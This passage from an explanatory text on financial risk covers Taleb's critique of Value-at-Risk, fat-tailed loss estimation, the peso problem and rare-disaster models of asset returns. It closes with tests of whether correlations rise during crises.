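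Finger's twenty largest surprises show how much the estimated probability of a 25-sigma loss depends on the threshold *u*. Setting β = ξ*u* simplifies the formula to (loss/*u*)^(−1/ξ), and the best estimate of ξ is then the average of ln(loss/*u*) over the losses above the threshold. With a threshold of 7 sigma, six losses in 30,000 days qualify and ξ is 0.37. The daily probability of a loss above 25 sigma is therefore 6/30,000 × (25/7)^(−2.72), or about 6 in a million.

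| Threshold | Losses above it | Estimate of ξ | A 25-sigma loss once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 sigma | 19 | 0.27 | 1,500 years |
| 6.4 sigma | 12 | 0.25 | 2,400 years |
| 7.0 sigma | 6 | 0.37 | 640 years |

Raising the threshold from 6.4 to 7 sigma makes the estimated frequency of the loss almost four times as high, using the same data and formula. A lower threshold leaves more losses to fit, but the theorem holds only far out in the tail, and less extreme losses may follow a different curve. A higher threshold reduces that risk but leaves very little data. With six losses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.15, and moving ξ by that much in either direction changes the estimate from 640 years to 230 or 6,900.

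Analysts usually try many thresholds and look for a range over which the estimate of ξ stays steady. This helps with losses about as large as those in the record. But the worst loss on Finger's list, which covers more than a century, is 13.3 sigma, so an estimate for a 25-sigma loss extends the curve to nearly twice that size, where no data exist to check it. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argues that nobody should trust such estimates.

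## Taleb's objection that extreme losses cannot be estimated

Taleb attacked VaR in an interview with the magazine *Derivatives Strategy* at the start of 1997, while banks were still adopting the method. Philippe Jorion, who had written a book on VaR, defended it. Taleb (1997) replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* that the two agreed on many core points and differed mainly on the conclusion. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, and Taleb wanted banks to stop using it.

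Taleb wrote that VaR would be a wonderful measurement if anyone had models designed for the purpose and knew their parameters. He thought nobody met those conditions for moves of more than two sigma, or for portfolios of many securities. In portfolios of 75 securities, which is small for a trading room, he had often seen moves of seven sigma or more in quiet markets.

Jorion's side of the exchange appears in the papers of a September 2009 congressional hearing, *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2010). He argued that the purpose of VaR is "not to describe the worst possible outcomes". A bank that calculates it has to confront its exposures and set up a proper risk management function, so the process may matter as much as the number. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, had already acknowledged that VaR figures have sampling error and set out how to analyse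 and reduce it, but he still called VaR "indispensable".

If the example portfolio's returns are normal and its volatility is steady, as is usually assumed, the error in estimating VaR is small. With 250 days of data, the volatility estimate has a standard error of 4.5%, so the VaR estimate of $2.33 million has a standard error of about $100,000. Much of Taleb's later work attacks this kind of calculation.

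### When one day dominates the data

The standard error of a volatility estimate depends on the fourth moment of returns, the average of each return raised to the fourth power. Dividing the fourth moment by the square of the variance gives kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Raising returns to the fourth power gives extreme days so much weight that a single 20% daily fall adds as much to the total as 160,000 days with moves of 1%.

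Taleb's 2011 testimony to Congress, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, includes his 2009 article *Errors, Robustness, and the Fourth Quadrant*. The article reports how much of the fourth moment of returns in each of 43 markets came from the largest single day. In 10,000 days of normally distributed returns, the expected share is about 0.6%.

| Market | Years of data | Share from the largest day |
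|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 94% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 79% |
| Nikkei (Japanese shares) | 23 | 72% |
| Yen against the dollar | 38 | 27% |
| Gold | 35 | 4% |
| Wheat | 49 | 2% |

The S&P's largest one-day move was the crash of October 1987. With the kurtosis of 38 that Taleb reports for the index, the standard error of a 250-day volatility estimate is about 19%, compared with about 9% if the crash is excluded. An analyst working in September 1987 would therefore have underestimated both the volatility and the error in that estimate.

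The S&P and silver are among the worst cases. The largest day supplied more than half of the fourth moment in only seven of the 43 markets. The median share was 12%, which is still 20 times the figure for a normal distribution. Some estimates are also less affected than others. A 99% VaR calculated by ranking past losses does not use the fourth moment, and in the S&P data of the previous section, three very different curves all came close to the true 99% threshold.

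Taleb drew the much broader conclusion that every method based on squared returns fails, including GARCH models and correlations. Finger's test on the Dow is evidence against a conclusion that broad, because a GARCH model with a fat-tailed distribution fitted far better than the normal curve.

### How slowly averages settle

With thin tails, halving the error of an average takes four times as much data. Taleb (2020) writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that most standard statistics come from theorems designed for thin tails, and that statisticians must adapt them to fat tails or abandon them.

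The size of the problem depends on the tail exponent, α. In a fat-tailed distribution of the kind Taleb has in mind, the probability of a loss larger than *x* is, for large losses,

Pr[loss > *x*] = *K* × *x*^(−α)

where *K* is a constant. The exponent is the inverse of the shape parameter ξ from the previous section, so a low α means a fat tail. If α is between 1 and 2, the error of an average shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−(1 − 1/α)), where *n* is the number of observations. At α = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data. At α = 1.16, it takes about 150 times as much.

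Share returns often have a tail exponent α of around 3, so their plain average is fairly reliable. But variance is an average of squared returns, and squaring halves the exponent to 1.5. Halving the error in the variance therefore requires eight times as much data, for example 80 years instead of ten. The fourth power of returns has an exponent of 0.75. The true average is infinite for any exponent of 1 or below, so the sample average of the fourth powers never settles.

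A fat-tailed market can also look calmer for long stretches than one whose returns follow the normal curve. Under the normal curve, 16% of returns are more than one standard deviation above the average. Taleb puts the figure in real markets at 7% to 10%, but says the moves that do occur are larger.

He also claims that, contrary to textbooks, returns do not get closer to a normal distribution over longer periods, but his own table only partly supports this. Kurtosis was lower for 66-day returns than for one-day returns in 37 of the 43 markets, and for the S&P it fell from 38 to 5. Taleb argues that a sample of 66-day returns is small, so its kurtosis tends to be low until the next very large move. He may well be right, but the table is then consistent with both his view and the textbook one.

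### Small errors in the tail exponent

Suppose an analyst knows that the example portfolio's 99% VaR is exactly $2.33 million and that losses beyond it follow the formula above, but doesn't know α. The probability of a loss at least ten times as large, $23.3 million, is then 1% × 10^(−α) on any day.

| α | Average loss on days beyond the VaR | A loss above $23.3 million once in | Expected yearly loss from such days |
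|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.7 million | 40 years | $1.2 million |
| 3 | $3.5 million | 400 years | $87,000 |
| 4 | $3.1 million | 4,000 years | $7,800 |

(The averages ignore the fact that a $100 million portfolio cannot lose more than $100 million.)

All three rows have the same VaR, and the average loss beyond it varies by only half. But each step in α changes the frequency of the very large loss tenfold, and the expected yearly cost slightly more. This sensitivity is Taleb's strongest point, because α is hard to measure. He reports more than 40,000 estimates of α from samples of different economic variables, with an average error of more than 1. He calculates that a change in α smaller than this error could multiply the expected loss beyond a distant threshold by more than ten. He adds that extreme value theory does not help, because it depends on the same exponent.

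A good reply from extreme value theory is that a wide confidence interval can still be informative. The usual standard error of α is α divided by the square root of the number of tail losses. Forty years of data contain about 100 days with losses beyond the 99% VaR. If the estimate of α is 3, its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 3.6, and a loss above $23.3 million should occur between once in 100 years and once in 1,500 years. Under the normal curve, the average wait would be more than 10¹¹⁶ years. Even from the wide interval, a bank can learn that the loss could happen within a working lifetime.

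The same interval is nearly useless for some other purposes. An insurer covering losses above $23.3 million would need to charge a premium about 25 times as high at one end of the interval as at the other. With ten years of data, the interval widens to 27 to 6,000 years. Both calculations also treat the tail losses as independent, although they come in clusters, and assume the formula holds far beyond the largest recorded loss.

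Taleb has another, weaker argument about sensitivity. He told Congress that tiny errors in the inputs can understate the probability of a 12-sigma event by a factor of close to a trillion, even if the model is right. This is true of the normal curve. If actual volatility is 27% higher than estimated, a 12-sigma loss becomes a loss of about 9.4 sigma, which is roughly a trillion times as likely. In a distribution with an α of 3, the same error only doubles the probability. Taleb's example is therefore a much stronger argument against using the normal curve than against estimating extreme losses.

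### Predicting a crisis without knowing its size

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) distinguishes predicting whether an event will happen from predicting how much it will cost. Someone who bets a fixed sum on an election needs only the probability, but someone who owns shares or lends money also needs the size of the loss. He reports in the 2009 article that Morgan Stanley predicted a credit crisis and still needed a rescue because it had not foreseen how large the losses would be.

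Under a normal curve, the average loss beyond 10 sigma is barely more than 10 sigma, so large losses have a typical size. For 43 markets, Taleb measured falls in mean absolute deviations (the average distance of a return from zero or from its mean). Falls of more than 5 deviations averaged 6.7, falls of more than 10 averaged 14.7, and falls of more than 20 averaged 38.8. The last average comes from just 11 falls.

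The article crosses this distinction with the difference between thin and fat tails, which gives four cases:

| | Only whether it happens matters | The size matters |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Extremely safe to forecast | Safe |
| Fat tails | Safe | Dangerous: the "fourth quadrant" |

Taleb would let forecasters use the best model they can find in the three safe quadrants, but he thinks no model is better than just any model in the fourth.

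To support this, Taleb added up each market's moves of more than 7% in one year and plotted the total against the next year's total. Large moves in one year did not appear to predict large moves in the next, though the average size of all moves did predict the next year's average. The result for average moves supports using VaR as Jorion intended, to measure risk in ordinary conditions. The result for large moves weakens the case for treating the last crisis as a guide to the next one, although large moves could still have a stable frequency over a century.

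### Whether a wrong number is worse than none

Taleb (2009), in *Report on The Risks of Financial Modeling, VaR and the Economic Breakdown*, his written testimony to the hearing, disagrees with the many risk managers who accept these limits but still want the number because they think a rough figure does no harm. As a trader in the early 1990s, he had seen VaR understate a portfolio's risk by a factor of 100, so someone who had planned to lose at most $100,000 lost $10 million. He argued that people borrow more when they believe they can measure the risk of ruin, and that this kind of measurement drove the leverage that caused the crisis.

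His experimental evidence concerns anchoring, people's tendency to move their judgements towards a number they have just seen. German judges who rolled dice before sentencing gave 50% longer sentences when the dice showed a high number. In an experiment by Mary Kate Stimmler, people given a complicated formula took more risk than people given a simple one that produced the same answer.

These experiments show that a number can influence people who know it is irrelevant, but not that VaR does more harm than good. Unlike a roll of the dice, VaR contains real information about risk on most days, and a bank without it would still rely on something else, perhaps a trader's confidence.

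The five largest American investment banks are a more relevant example. Brad Miller, who chaired the hearing, said they had pushed for a 2004 rule change that let them use their own models to set capital, and had told regulators that a low VaR justified holding less. By the time he spoke, three of them, Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers, no longer existed as independent firms. In his testimony Taleb also quoted warnings from his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In one, he described the mortgage company Fannie Mae as "sitting on a barrel of dynamite" while its large staff of scientists considered the danger unlikely. The US government took control of Fannie Mae in September 2008.

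Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk at Salomon Brothers and Morgan Stanley, told the same hearing that VaR was not central to the crisis. The banks' holdings of mortgage securities had grown from a few billion dollars to 30 or 40 billion, which anyone could see without a model. He blamed "sheer stupidity or collective management failure". Some banks had left these securities out of their VaR, partly because their top credit rating, AAA, made them seem safe. His account weakens the case against VaR in particular, but it also gives Taleb another example, since an AAA rating is itself an estimate that a large loss is very unlikely.

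Jorion later studied whether VaR had worsened the 1998 crisis and found no evidence that it had, according to the Risk.net report *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic*.

### Limiting exposure instead

Taleb proposes instead that firms limit what they can lose, since they cannot change the distribution of market moves. An investor who keeps $90 million in Treasury bills and puts $10 million into very risky assets can lose about $10 million, whatever the value of α. Insurance can also set a maximum loss, though Taleb prefers changing the holdings. He told the hearing that buying default protection from a bank was like buying insurance on the Titanic from someone on board.

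Taleb favours limits on bank leverage, which anyone can calculate without estimating probabilities. He also recommends spare capital, which looks wasteful in good years, and compares it to a second kidney.

Another check is whether losses accelerate as prices fall. Suppose a bank would lose $1 million if share prices fell by 10% and $5 million if they fell by 20%. If it forecasts a 10% fall, but no fall and a 20% fall are equally likely, its expected loss is $2.5 million, not $1 million. The forecast is right on average, but the error around it adds $1.5 million to the expected loss. Taleb calls such a position "concave to model error". An investor who owns shares without borrowing loses twice as much when the fall is twice as large, so errors in either direction cancel out.

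The bank can do this calculation without estimating how likely either fall is, but it has to decide how large a fall to test. An option that loses money only after a 30% fall would pass both tests above.

Limits on leverage have a similar weakness, which Gregg Berman of RiskMetrics described to the committee. Early risk managers measured risk by the size of a position, but stopped because $10 million of government bonds is far less risky than $10 million of shares in an internet start-up. Some derivatives have no meaningful size. A bank with a fixed leverage limit can therefore increase its risk by swapping safe assets for risky ones, and a regulator trying to prevent this has to estimate which assets are risky.

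### What remains in dispute

*The Economics of Models* (2009), on the blog The Baseline Scenario, noted that Taleb and Berman agreed to a surprising degree on the problems with VaR. In 1997 Taleb wanted risk managers to list what their firm would lose at given prices, without attaching probabilities. Berman, whose company sold VaR software, proposed a very similar method for bank capital, in which regulators would choose a set of adverse conditions and ask each bank how much it would lose in them. He would keep VaR for day-to-day trading decisions. Bookstaber wanted scenarios and a leverage ratio alongside VaR, and thought fattening the model's tails was about as useful as telling a manager to be careful.

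Taleb does not reject tail models entirely. He recommends using power laws, distributions that follow the formula above, to find out how much a result depends on α. When he lowered α from 2.3 to 2 in an analysis of publishing, the estimated sales of books that sell more than a million copies tripled. The remaining disagreement is about whether a rough estimate of a tail probability improves decisions based on it.

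The usefulness of an imprecise estimate of α depends on the decision. Suppose the owner of the example portfolio wants a loss above $23.3 million to happen no more than once in 1,000 years. If α is 3, the owner must reduce the position from $100 million to $74 million. The position must fall to about $39 million if α is 2.4, the pessimistic end of the interval from forty years of data, and to $20 million if α is 2. If α is above about 3.4, no reduction is needed. Even a poor estimate is useful here, because the owner can choose the position that is safe at the lowest plausible value of α. Holding $74 million on the basis of the central estimate alone is dangerous because α could be lower than 3.

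Tests of actual forecasts favour Jorion for moderately rare losses. Chiriac and Pohlmeier found that a fat-tailed model with twenty years of data kept exceptions close to 1% for large companies even in 2007–09. Taleb's caution is better founded for losses expected once in a century, because hardly any record is long enough to check such forecasts. Comparing banks that used tail estimates with similar banks that relied on exposure limits alone would do most to settle the argument, but none of this evidence does so.

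## Allowing for disasters missing from the record: the peso problem

From 1954 until the end of August 1976, the Mexican government kept the peso at 8 US cents. Mexican bank deposits nevertheless paid more interest than American ones. The peso also sold for less than 8 cents in the forward market, where traders agree today on the price of a later exchange. Anyone who bought pesos forward made a profit each time a contract came due. In data up to mid-1976, the sellers seemed to be repeating the same mistake. Then the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46%.

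Economists usually credit Milton Friedman with the explanation that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a devaluation. Many also credit him with the phrase "peso problem", though nobody has established who coined it. Kenneth Rogoff studied expectations in the foreign exchange market in a 1977 manuscript, and the phrase was in print by 1980, in the title of Krasker's *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*.

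Suppose a peso was worth 8 cents and traders thought there was a 10% chance of a 46% devaluation in the coming year. The expected value of a peso would then be 8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.54) = 7.63 cents. Someone who bought forward at that price would gain 0.37 cents in every year without a devaluation. The usual test of an efficient market checks whether such forecast errors average out to zero. Before the devaluation they all have the same sign, so the market fails the test even if the traders judged the risk perfectly. Krasker showed this problem in the German hyperinflation of the 1920s. Earlier researchers had concluded that the forward market between the mark and the pound was inefficient, but a test that allowed for a large, unlikely change reversed their conclusion.

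The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) describes a peso problem as a case in which prices allow for extreme events, making a market look flawed when it may not be. A risk manager who relies on a record that lacks such events makes a more expensive error, because a dangerous position looks safe.

### A strategy that earns 3% until it loses half

Take a strategy that earns 3% in a normal year and has a 5% chance each year of losing 50%. Its true average return is 0.95 × 3% − 0.05 × 50% = 0.35% a year. These are the records it can produce over ten years:

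| Disasters in ten years | Probability | Average yearly return in the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| One | 31.5% | −2.3% |
| Two or more | 8.6% | −7.6% or worse |

About 60% of ten-year records contain only 3% gains, and no possible record has an average close to the true mean of 0.35%. In a record without a disaster, measured volatility is zero and historical simulation gives a one-year 99% VaR of no loss. The true VaR is a 50% loss, because the annual probability of a disaster exceeds 1%.

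Even the strategy's true average return overstates what an investor who reinvests everything would earn. That investor needs a 100% gain to recover from a 50% loss, and over the long run loses about 0.7% a year.

### What ten clean years can rule out

A record with no disasters still puts a ceiling on how frequent they can be. If the chance of a disaster is *q* each year and the years are independent, the probability of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability falls to 5%:

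*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten years, that is 26%. A higher rate would have produced a clean decade less than one time in twenty.

| Clean years | Highest annual rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 298 | 1.0% |

For long records the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Observing more often does not lower the bound on the annual rate. Ten years contain about 2,500 trading days, so the bound on the daily rate is 0.12%, which compounds to the same 26% a year.

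The strategy above breaks even if the annual chance of disaster is 5.7%. An investor would therefore need 52 years without a disaster to conclude from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the strategy makes money on average. The investor would also have to know that a disaster costs no more than 50%.

The bound is different from a best guess, which after only ten years depends heavily on initial beliefs. Someone who initially thought every value of *q* equally likely would, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance of one in the next year at one in twelve, or about 8%. Someone who had good reasons to expect a lower rate would end with a lower figure. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, and the evidence that long calm precedes banking crises is a reason to doubt that.

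### The Swiss franc in January 2015

On 6 September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited foreign currency to prevent this. Investors looking for safety had been driving up the franc, which hurt Swiss exporters. The floor held for three years and four months. In its last two months, the euro stayed within about 1% of it.

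A Swiss investor might have held 100 million francs' worth of euros at the start of 2015. With a daily volatility of 0.1%, a plausible figure for those months, the normal formula gives a one-day 99% VaR of 233,000 francs. The 1996 Basel rule would have required a bank with this position to hold about 2.2 million francs of capital.

On 15 January 2015 the central bank removed the floor without warning. Days earlier its vice-chairman had called the floor the cornerstone of its policy. The euro briefly traded below 0.90 francs and ended the day near 1.00. A fall from 1.20 to 1.00 cost the investor 16.7 million francs, 72 times the VaR and more than seven times the capital. Under the model, it was a 167-sigma loss. Clients of FXCM, a large American currency broker, owed it about $225 million for losses beyond their deposits.

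Fitting a fat-tailed curve to prices from the period of the floor would have helped little. The central bank's purchases had removed large falls in the euro from the data, so the small moves that remained gave no information about what would happen once the purchases stopped. By the formula above, three years and four months without the floor breaking were compatible with an annual chance of up to 59% that it would break.

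Older data gave a better idea of the possible loss. In August 2011 the euro had come close to one franc, and the euro jumped by about 8% on the day the bank announced the floor. An analyst who asked where the euro would trade without the floor could have roughly estimated the size of the loss, but not its date or probability.

### Rare disasters and the return on shares

Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets, a puzzle Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott posed in 1985. From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned an average of 6.98% a year after inflation, while short-term government debt returned 0.80%, a gap of about 6.2 percentage points. A standard economic model, fitted to fluctuations in American consumption, could produce a gap of at most about 0.4 points.

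Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a rare crash to Mehra and Prescott's model. In one version, output halves in a single year and then grows at its normal rate from the lower level. A crash probability of between 0.08% and 0.3% a year was enough to produce a gap of about 6 percentage points between the returns on shares and safe assets. If crashes are that rare, a 90-year record has at least a 76% chance of containing none. On this view, shareholders earned high returns partly as compensation for the risk of crashes that happened not to occur.

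The result also depends on risk aversion, γ. In these models, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. With a γ of 4, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Investors therefore hold an asset that loses money at such a time only if its return in normal years is high. Rietz needed a γ of roughly 5 to 7 if output halves in a crash. If output falls by a quarter, he needed a γ above 8 and a crash probability of at least 0.8%.

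Mehra and Prescott replied to Rietz in *The equity risk premium* (1988). They did not accept his solution and set out what would count as one. Most economists were also unconvinced. Barro, in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), thought this was mainly because they believed disasters had never been as large and frequent as Rietz's solution required, so he counted disasters in other countries' records.

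He examined 35 countries over the twentieth century and counted every peak-to-trough fall of at least 15% in output per person. He left out five falls that followed the end of a war, because consumers had mostly not cut their spending. That left 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, or 1.7% a year. The average fall was 29%, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64%. The United States had one disaster, the Great Depression, and Britain had none, so an analyst with a hundred years of British data would have found no disasters.

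In Barro's model, the expected return on shares exceeds that on government bills by

γσ² + *p*(1 − *q*) × E[(1 − *b*)^(−γ) − (1 − *b*)^(1−γ) − *b*]

Here *p* is the annual probability of a disaster, *b* is the fraction of output lost, and σ is the volatility of growth in normal years, about 2%. The chance that the government partly defaults on its bills during a disaster, usually through inflation, is now *q*, and he set it at 40%. E denotes an average over disasters of different sizes. Company debt makes shares riskier, so he multiplied the result by 1.5.

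Without disasters and with a γ of 4, the formula gives a gap of 0.24 points. Including the historical disasters raises it to 5.4 points, compared with about 7 in the data for the largest rich economies. With the same disasters but a γ of 3, the gap is only 2.4 points. The size of disasters matters even more than their frequency. At a γ of 4, a gap of 7 points requires either a 1% chance each year that output halves or a 13.9% chance each year that it falls by a quarter.

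In the model, leaving disasters out of the data raises the measured gap by only about 0.4 points. Nearly all of the gap is compensation for the risk of a loss at the worst possible time, so investors would earn it on average even if the record contained the right number of disasters. By contrast, almost all of the 3% strategy's apparent profit comes from the disaster's absence from the record.

### Sixty disasters or three

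The 60 disasters are far from independent, since most belong to the two world wars or the Great Depression. In a footnote, Barro offers an alternative count of three global shocks in a century, or 3% a year. A 95% confidence interval for the annual rate would run from 1.3% to 2.2% if all 60 disasters were independent, but with three events it runs from 0.6% to 8.8%.

Whether shocks are treated as independent or shared across countries affects how to interpret the calm after the war. From 1954 to 2004 none of the seven largest rich economies had a disaster by this definition, and standard tests did not reject a normal distribution for their growth rates, though the same tests rejected it for 1890–2004. If disasters struck each country independently at a rate of 1.7% a year, the chance of fifty years without one in any of the seven would be about 0.25%, so the calm would be strong evidence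 that the world had become safer. With shared shocks at 3% a year the chance is 22%, so luck is a reasonable explanation.

Barro also treats each fall in output as permanent. Later estimates from 24 countries suggest that consumption typically recovers about half of what it loses in a disaster. If so, investors should demand less compensation for disaster risk than his model implies.

### Markets that survived

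Adding more countries does not remove the bias if researchers can only study markets that survived. Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross made this argument about share returns in 1995. An investor in 1900 could not have known that the American market would stay open and Russia's would not, but economists later measured share returns mainly where long records existed.

Suppose 1,000 funds each follow the 3% strategy independently, with a 5% chance of disaster each year, and a database drops any fund that suffers one. After 60 years, about 46 funds remain. The zero-event formula gives each of them a 95% upper bound of 4.9% a year, which is below the true rate. A 95% bound is expected to be too low for about one in twenty of the original funds, but here it is too low for every fund left in the database.

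Economic records have gaps during disasters. Barro found complete returns on shares and bills for only 21 of the 60 disasters he studied. The German share data lack 1923–24 and 1945, and his main sample leaves out Russia, whose revolutionary government repudiated the country's bonds in 1918.

Survival probably explains only part of the high American returns. In their 2003 survey, *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, Mehra and Prescott accept this explanation for 1930–1955, when people had reason to doubt that capitalism would last and share prices were low. They argue that those fears had gone by 1960, yet returns stayed high until 2000. They attribute the later returns to lower taxes on dividends and new rules that let pension funds hold shares. This weakens the survival argument for the later period, although people could still have feared some other disaster.

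### Using option prices to infer an unseen loss

The modern carry trade resembles buying pesos forward. An investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate, lends in one with a high rate, and profits unless the high-rate currency falls too far against the other. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008) studied the trade for 20 currencies in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, and the data in the revised version run from 1976 to July 2009. An equal bet on each currency earned 4.8% a year with a volatility of 5.3%. American shares earned 5.8% above the safe rate, but with a volatility of 15.6%. The carry trade's worst month was March 1991, when it lost 8.9%.

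To find out whether investors were being paid for a disaster missing from the data, Burnside and colleagues compared the ordinary carry trade with an insured version, in which the investor also buys an option that caps the loss. Let *G* be the average gain in normal times, *L* the loss in a disaster, and *m* how many times more a dollar is worth in the disaster than in normal times. If the gain is fair payment for the risk,

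(1 − *p*) × *G* = *p* × *m* × *L*

The insured trade has to satisfy the same equation, with its own risk-adjusted gain *G*ᵢ and capped loss *L*ᵢ. Dividing one equation by the other removes *p* and *m*, which nobody can observe:

*L* = *L*ᵢ × *G* ÷ *G*ᵢ

The option price determines the most an insured position can lose. If that is 2% and insurance uses up half the gain, the unseen loss on the uninsured position is 4%. If insurance uses up nine-tenths of the gain, the unseen loss is 20%.

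In the data, insurance was cheap enough that the two versions earned similar amounts, so the implied loss was moderate. The gains could then be fair payment only if *m* was very large. On this account, the carry trade would lose a modest amount when investors could least afford it, whereas the usual picture is of a currency crash that wipes out years of profit.

### Whether an unseen disaster can explain anything

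An economist can fit any return by assuming an unobserved disaster of the right size and probability. A 3% gain in each year without a disaster would, on average, exactly offset a 9.1% annual chance of losing 30%, a 5.7% chance of losing 50% or a 2.9% chance of losing everything. Ten years without a disaster would not rule out any of these. Burnside and colleagues concede that their method can always produce values that fit.

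They responded by estimating *m* again from a different market. They compared American shares with and without options that insure against a fall, and the value of *m* that explained the carry trade also explained the return on shares. This is useful evidence because the two estimates could have disagreed, but it is not independent proof, since both calculations assume that the gains compensate investors for the risk of a disaster.

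Disaster records from other countries are a harder test of this explanation. Suppose the carry trade would lose 10% in a disaster, slightly more than in its worst month, and that disasters come at Barro's rate of 1.7% a year. For gains of 4.8% to be fair compensation for that risk, a dollar would have to be worth about 28 times as much to investors in the disaster as in normal times. With a γ of 4, consumption would have to fall by about 56%. Only five of the 60 disasters in Barro's sample were that severe. The explanation therefore holds only if investors fear a disaster close to the worst of the twentieth century, or are more averse to risk than Barro assumed.

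Barro's model can also be checked against interest rates. With a γ of 4, a rise of one percentage point in the probability of disaster lowers the expected return on government bills by 5.3 points, because worried people try to save more. Real interest rates should therefore fall when war or depression seems more likely. Barro notes that expected real rates in the United States were low during major wars, including the Second World War, and suggests that the model may explain this. A closer test requires a measure of how the probability of disaster changed from year to year. Most researchers have inferred it from asset prices, which makes the argument partly circular.

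All of these sources have known faults. Option prices, such as those after the 1987 crash, probably overstate the chance of a disaster. Other countries share the same wars and depressions, so their records are not fully independent evidence, and long histories tend to cover markets that survived. A country's own record can cover decades and still lack the event that matters. Post-war American data up to 2005, for example, included no large national fall in house prices.

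The most useful test for an investor in the 3% strategy may be the price of insurance against the 50% loss. If it costs 1% a year, the investor can buy it and still earn about 2%, provided the seller can pay when the loss occurs. If nobody will sell it for less than 3%, other traders probably regard the strategy's whole profit as payment for a loss that has not happened yet.

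## Estimating how far losses will occur together

A seller of insurance can usually pay one client's claim from the premiums of the others, but not if they all claim at once. Banks and funds that spread their money over many holdings depend on the same condition. If *n* equal holdings each have volatility σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

σ × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ)

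As the investor adds holdings, the first term shrinks and the second approaches ρ, so the portfolio's volatility cannot fall below σ√ρ. The table applies the formula to $100 million spread equally over 100 shares, each with a daily volatility of 3%.

| Correlation | Portfolio volatility as a share of one holding's | Equivalent number of independent holdings | One-day 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | $0.70 million |
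| 0.1 | 33% | 9.2 | $2.30 million |
| 0.3 | 55% | 3.3 | $3.87 million |
| 0.7 | 84% | 1.4 | $5.85 million |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | $6.98 million |

At a correlation of 0.1, this portfolio is nearly the same as the example in the earlier sections, with a daily volatility of about 1%. If the correlation rises to 0.7, the VaR rises to two and a half times its original level, even though no single share has become riskier. In a crisis, the shares usually become riskier as well. If each share's volatility also doubles, the VaR reaches $11.7 million, five times the original figure.

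Even a correlation too small to notice can matter in a large pool. Cooke, Kousky and Joe call these "micro correlations" and warn that they undermine diversification when an insurer combines many risks. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 equal policies in each of two regions, and any two policies have a correlation of 0.01. The two regional totals then have a correlation of 0.91. The insurer would need nearly 40,000 observations to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero by comparing two policies.

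### Whether correlations really rise in a crisis

Richard Bookstaber wrote in 1997 that "during major market events, correlations change dramatically." Risk managers call this correlation breakdown. The usual evidence for it came from comparing correlations on turbulent days with those on quiet days. In *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997) showed that this comparison produces an apparent breakdown even when the underlying correlation has not changed.

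Suppose two returns, *x* and *y*, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If an analyst selects a period in which the variance of *x* is *k* times its usual level, the correlation in that period will be

ρ ÷ √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/*k*)

With ρ = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the result is 0.76. To see why, suppose both returns normally have a volatility of 1%, and *y* equals half of *x* plus independent noise. In normal times, *x* accounts for a quarter of the variance of *y*. When the variance of *x* quadruples and the noise stays the same, *x* accounts for 57%. The two returns move more closely together, but a 1% fall in *x* still lowers *y* by half a percent.

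Boyer and colleagues measured the correlation between daily changes in the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar from 1991 to 1998. It was 0.50 over the whole period, 0.73 on the tenth of days with the largest moves in the mark, and 0.39 on the other days. This gap could arise even if the underlying correlation never changed. Nine times out of ten, normally distributed data with a constant correlation would produce figures between 0.71 and 0.83 for the first group of days and between 0.37 and 0.46 for the second. Boyer and colleagues leave open whether correlations are constant, and recommend estimating a model with separate quiet and hectic regimes before testing whether the correlation differs between them.

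In *Evaluating Correlation Breakdowns during Periods of Market Volatility*, Loretan and English (2000) also argued that higher volatility alone might explain why the yield gaps between different kinds of bonds became much more correlated in the autumn of 1998, when LTCM was failing.

*No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 1999) applied the correction to three crises. It defined contagion as a significant rise in the correlation between two countries' share markets after a shock to one of them. After the Hong Kong crash of October 1997, the uncorrected correlation with Hong Kong rose significantly in 15 of 27 other markets, but the corrected correlation rose significantly only in Italy. The correction reduced the count from six markets to none for the Mexican crisis of December 1994, and from four to none for the American crash of 1987.

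These tests had little power to detect a change. The Mexican crisis period lasted less than two weeks, and the corrected correlation between Mexico and Argentina was 0.50 with a standard error of 0.31. In the month after the Hong Kong crash, France's corrected correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.30 for the full period, but this did not qualify as contagion under the test. Corrected correlations were higher in the crisis month for 17 of the 27 markets.

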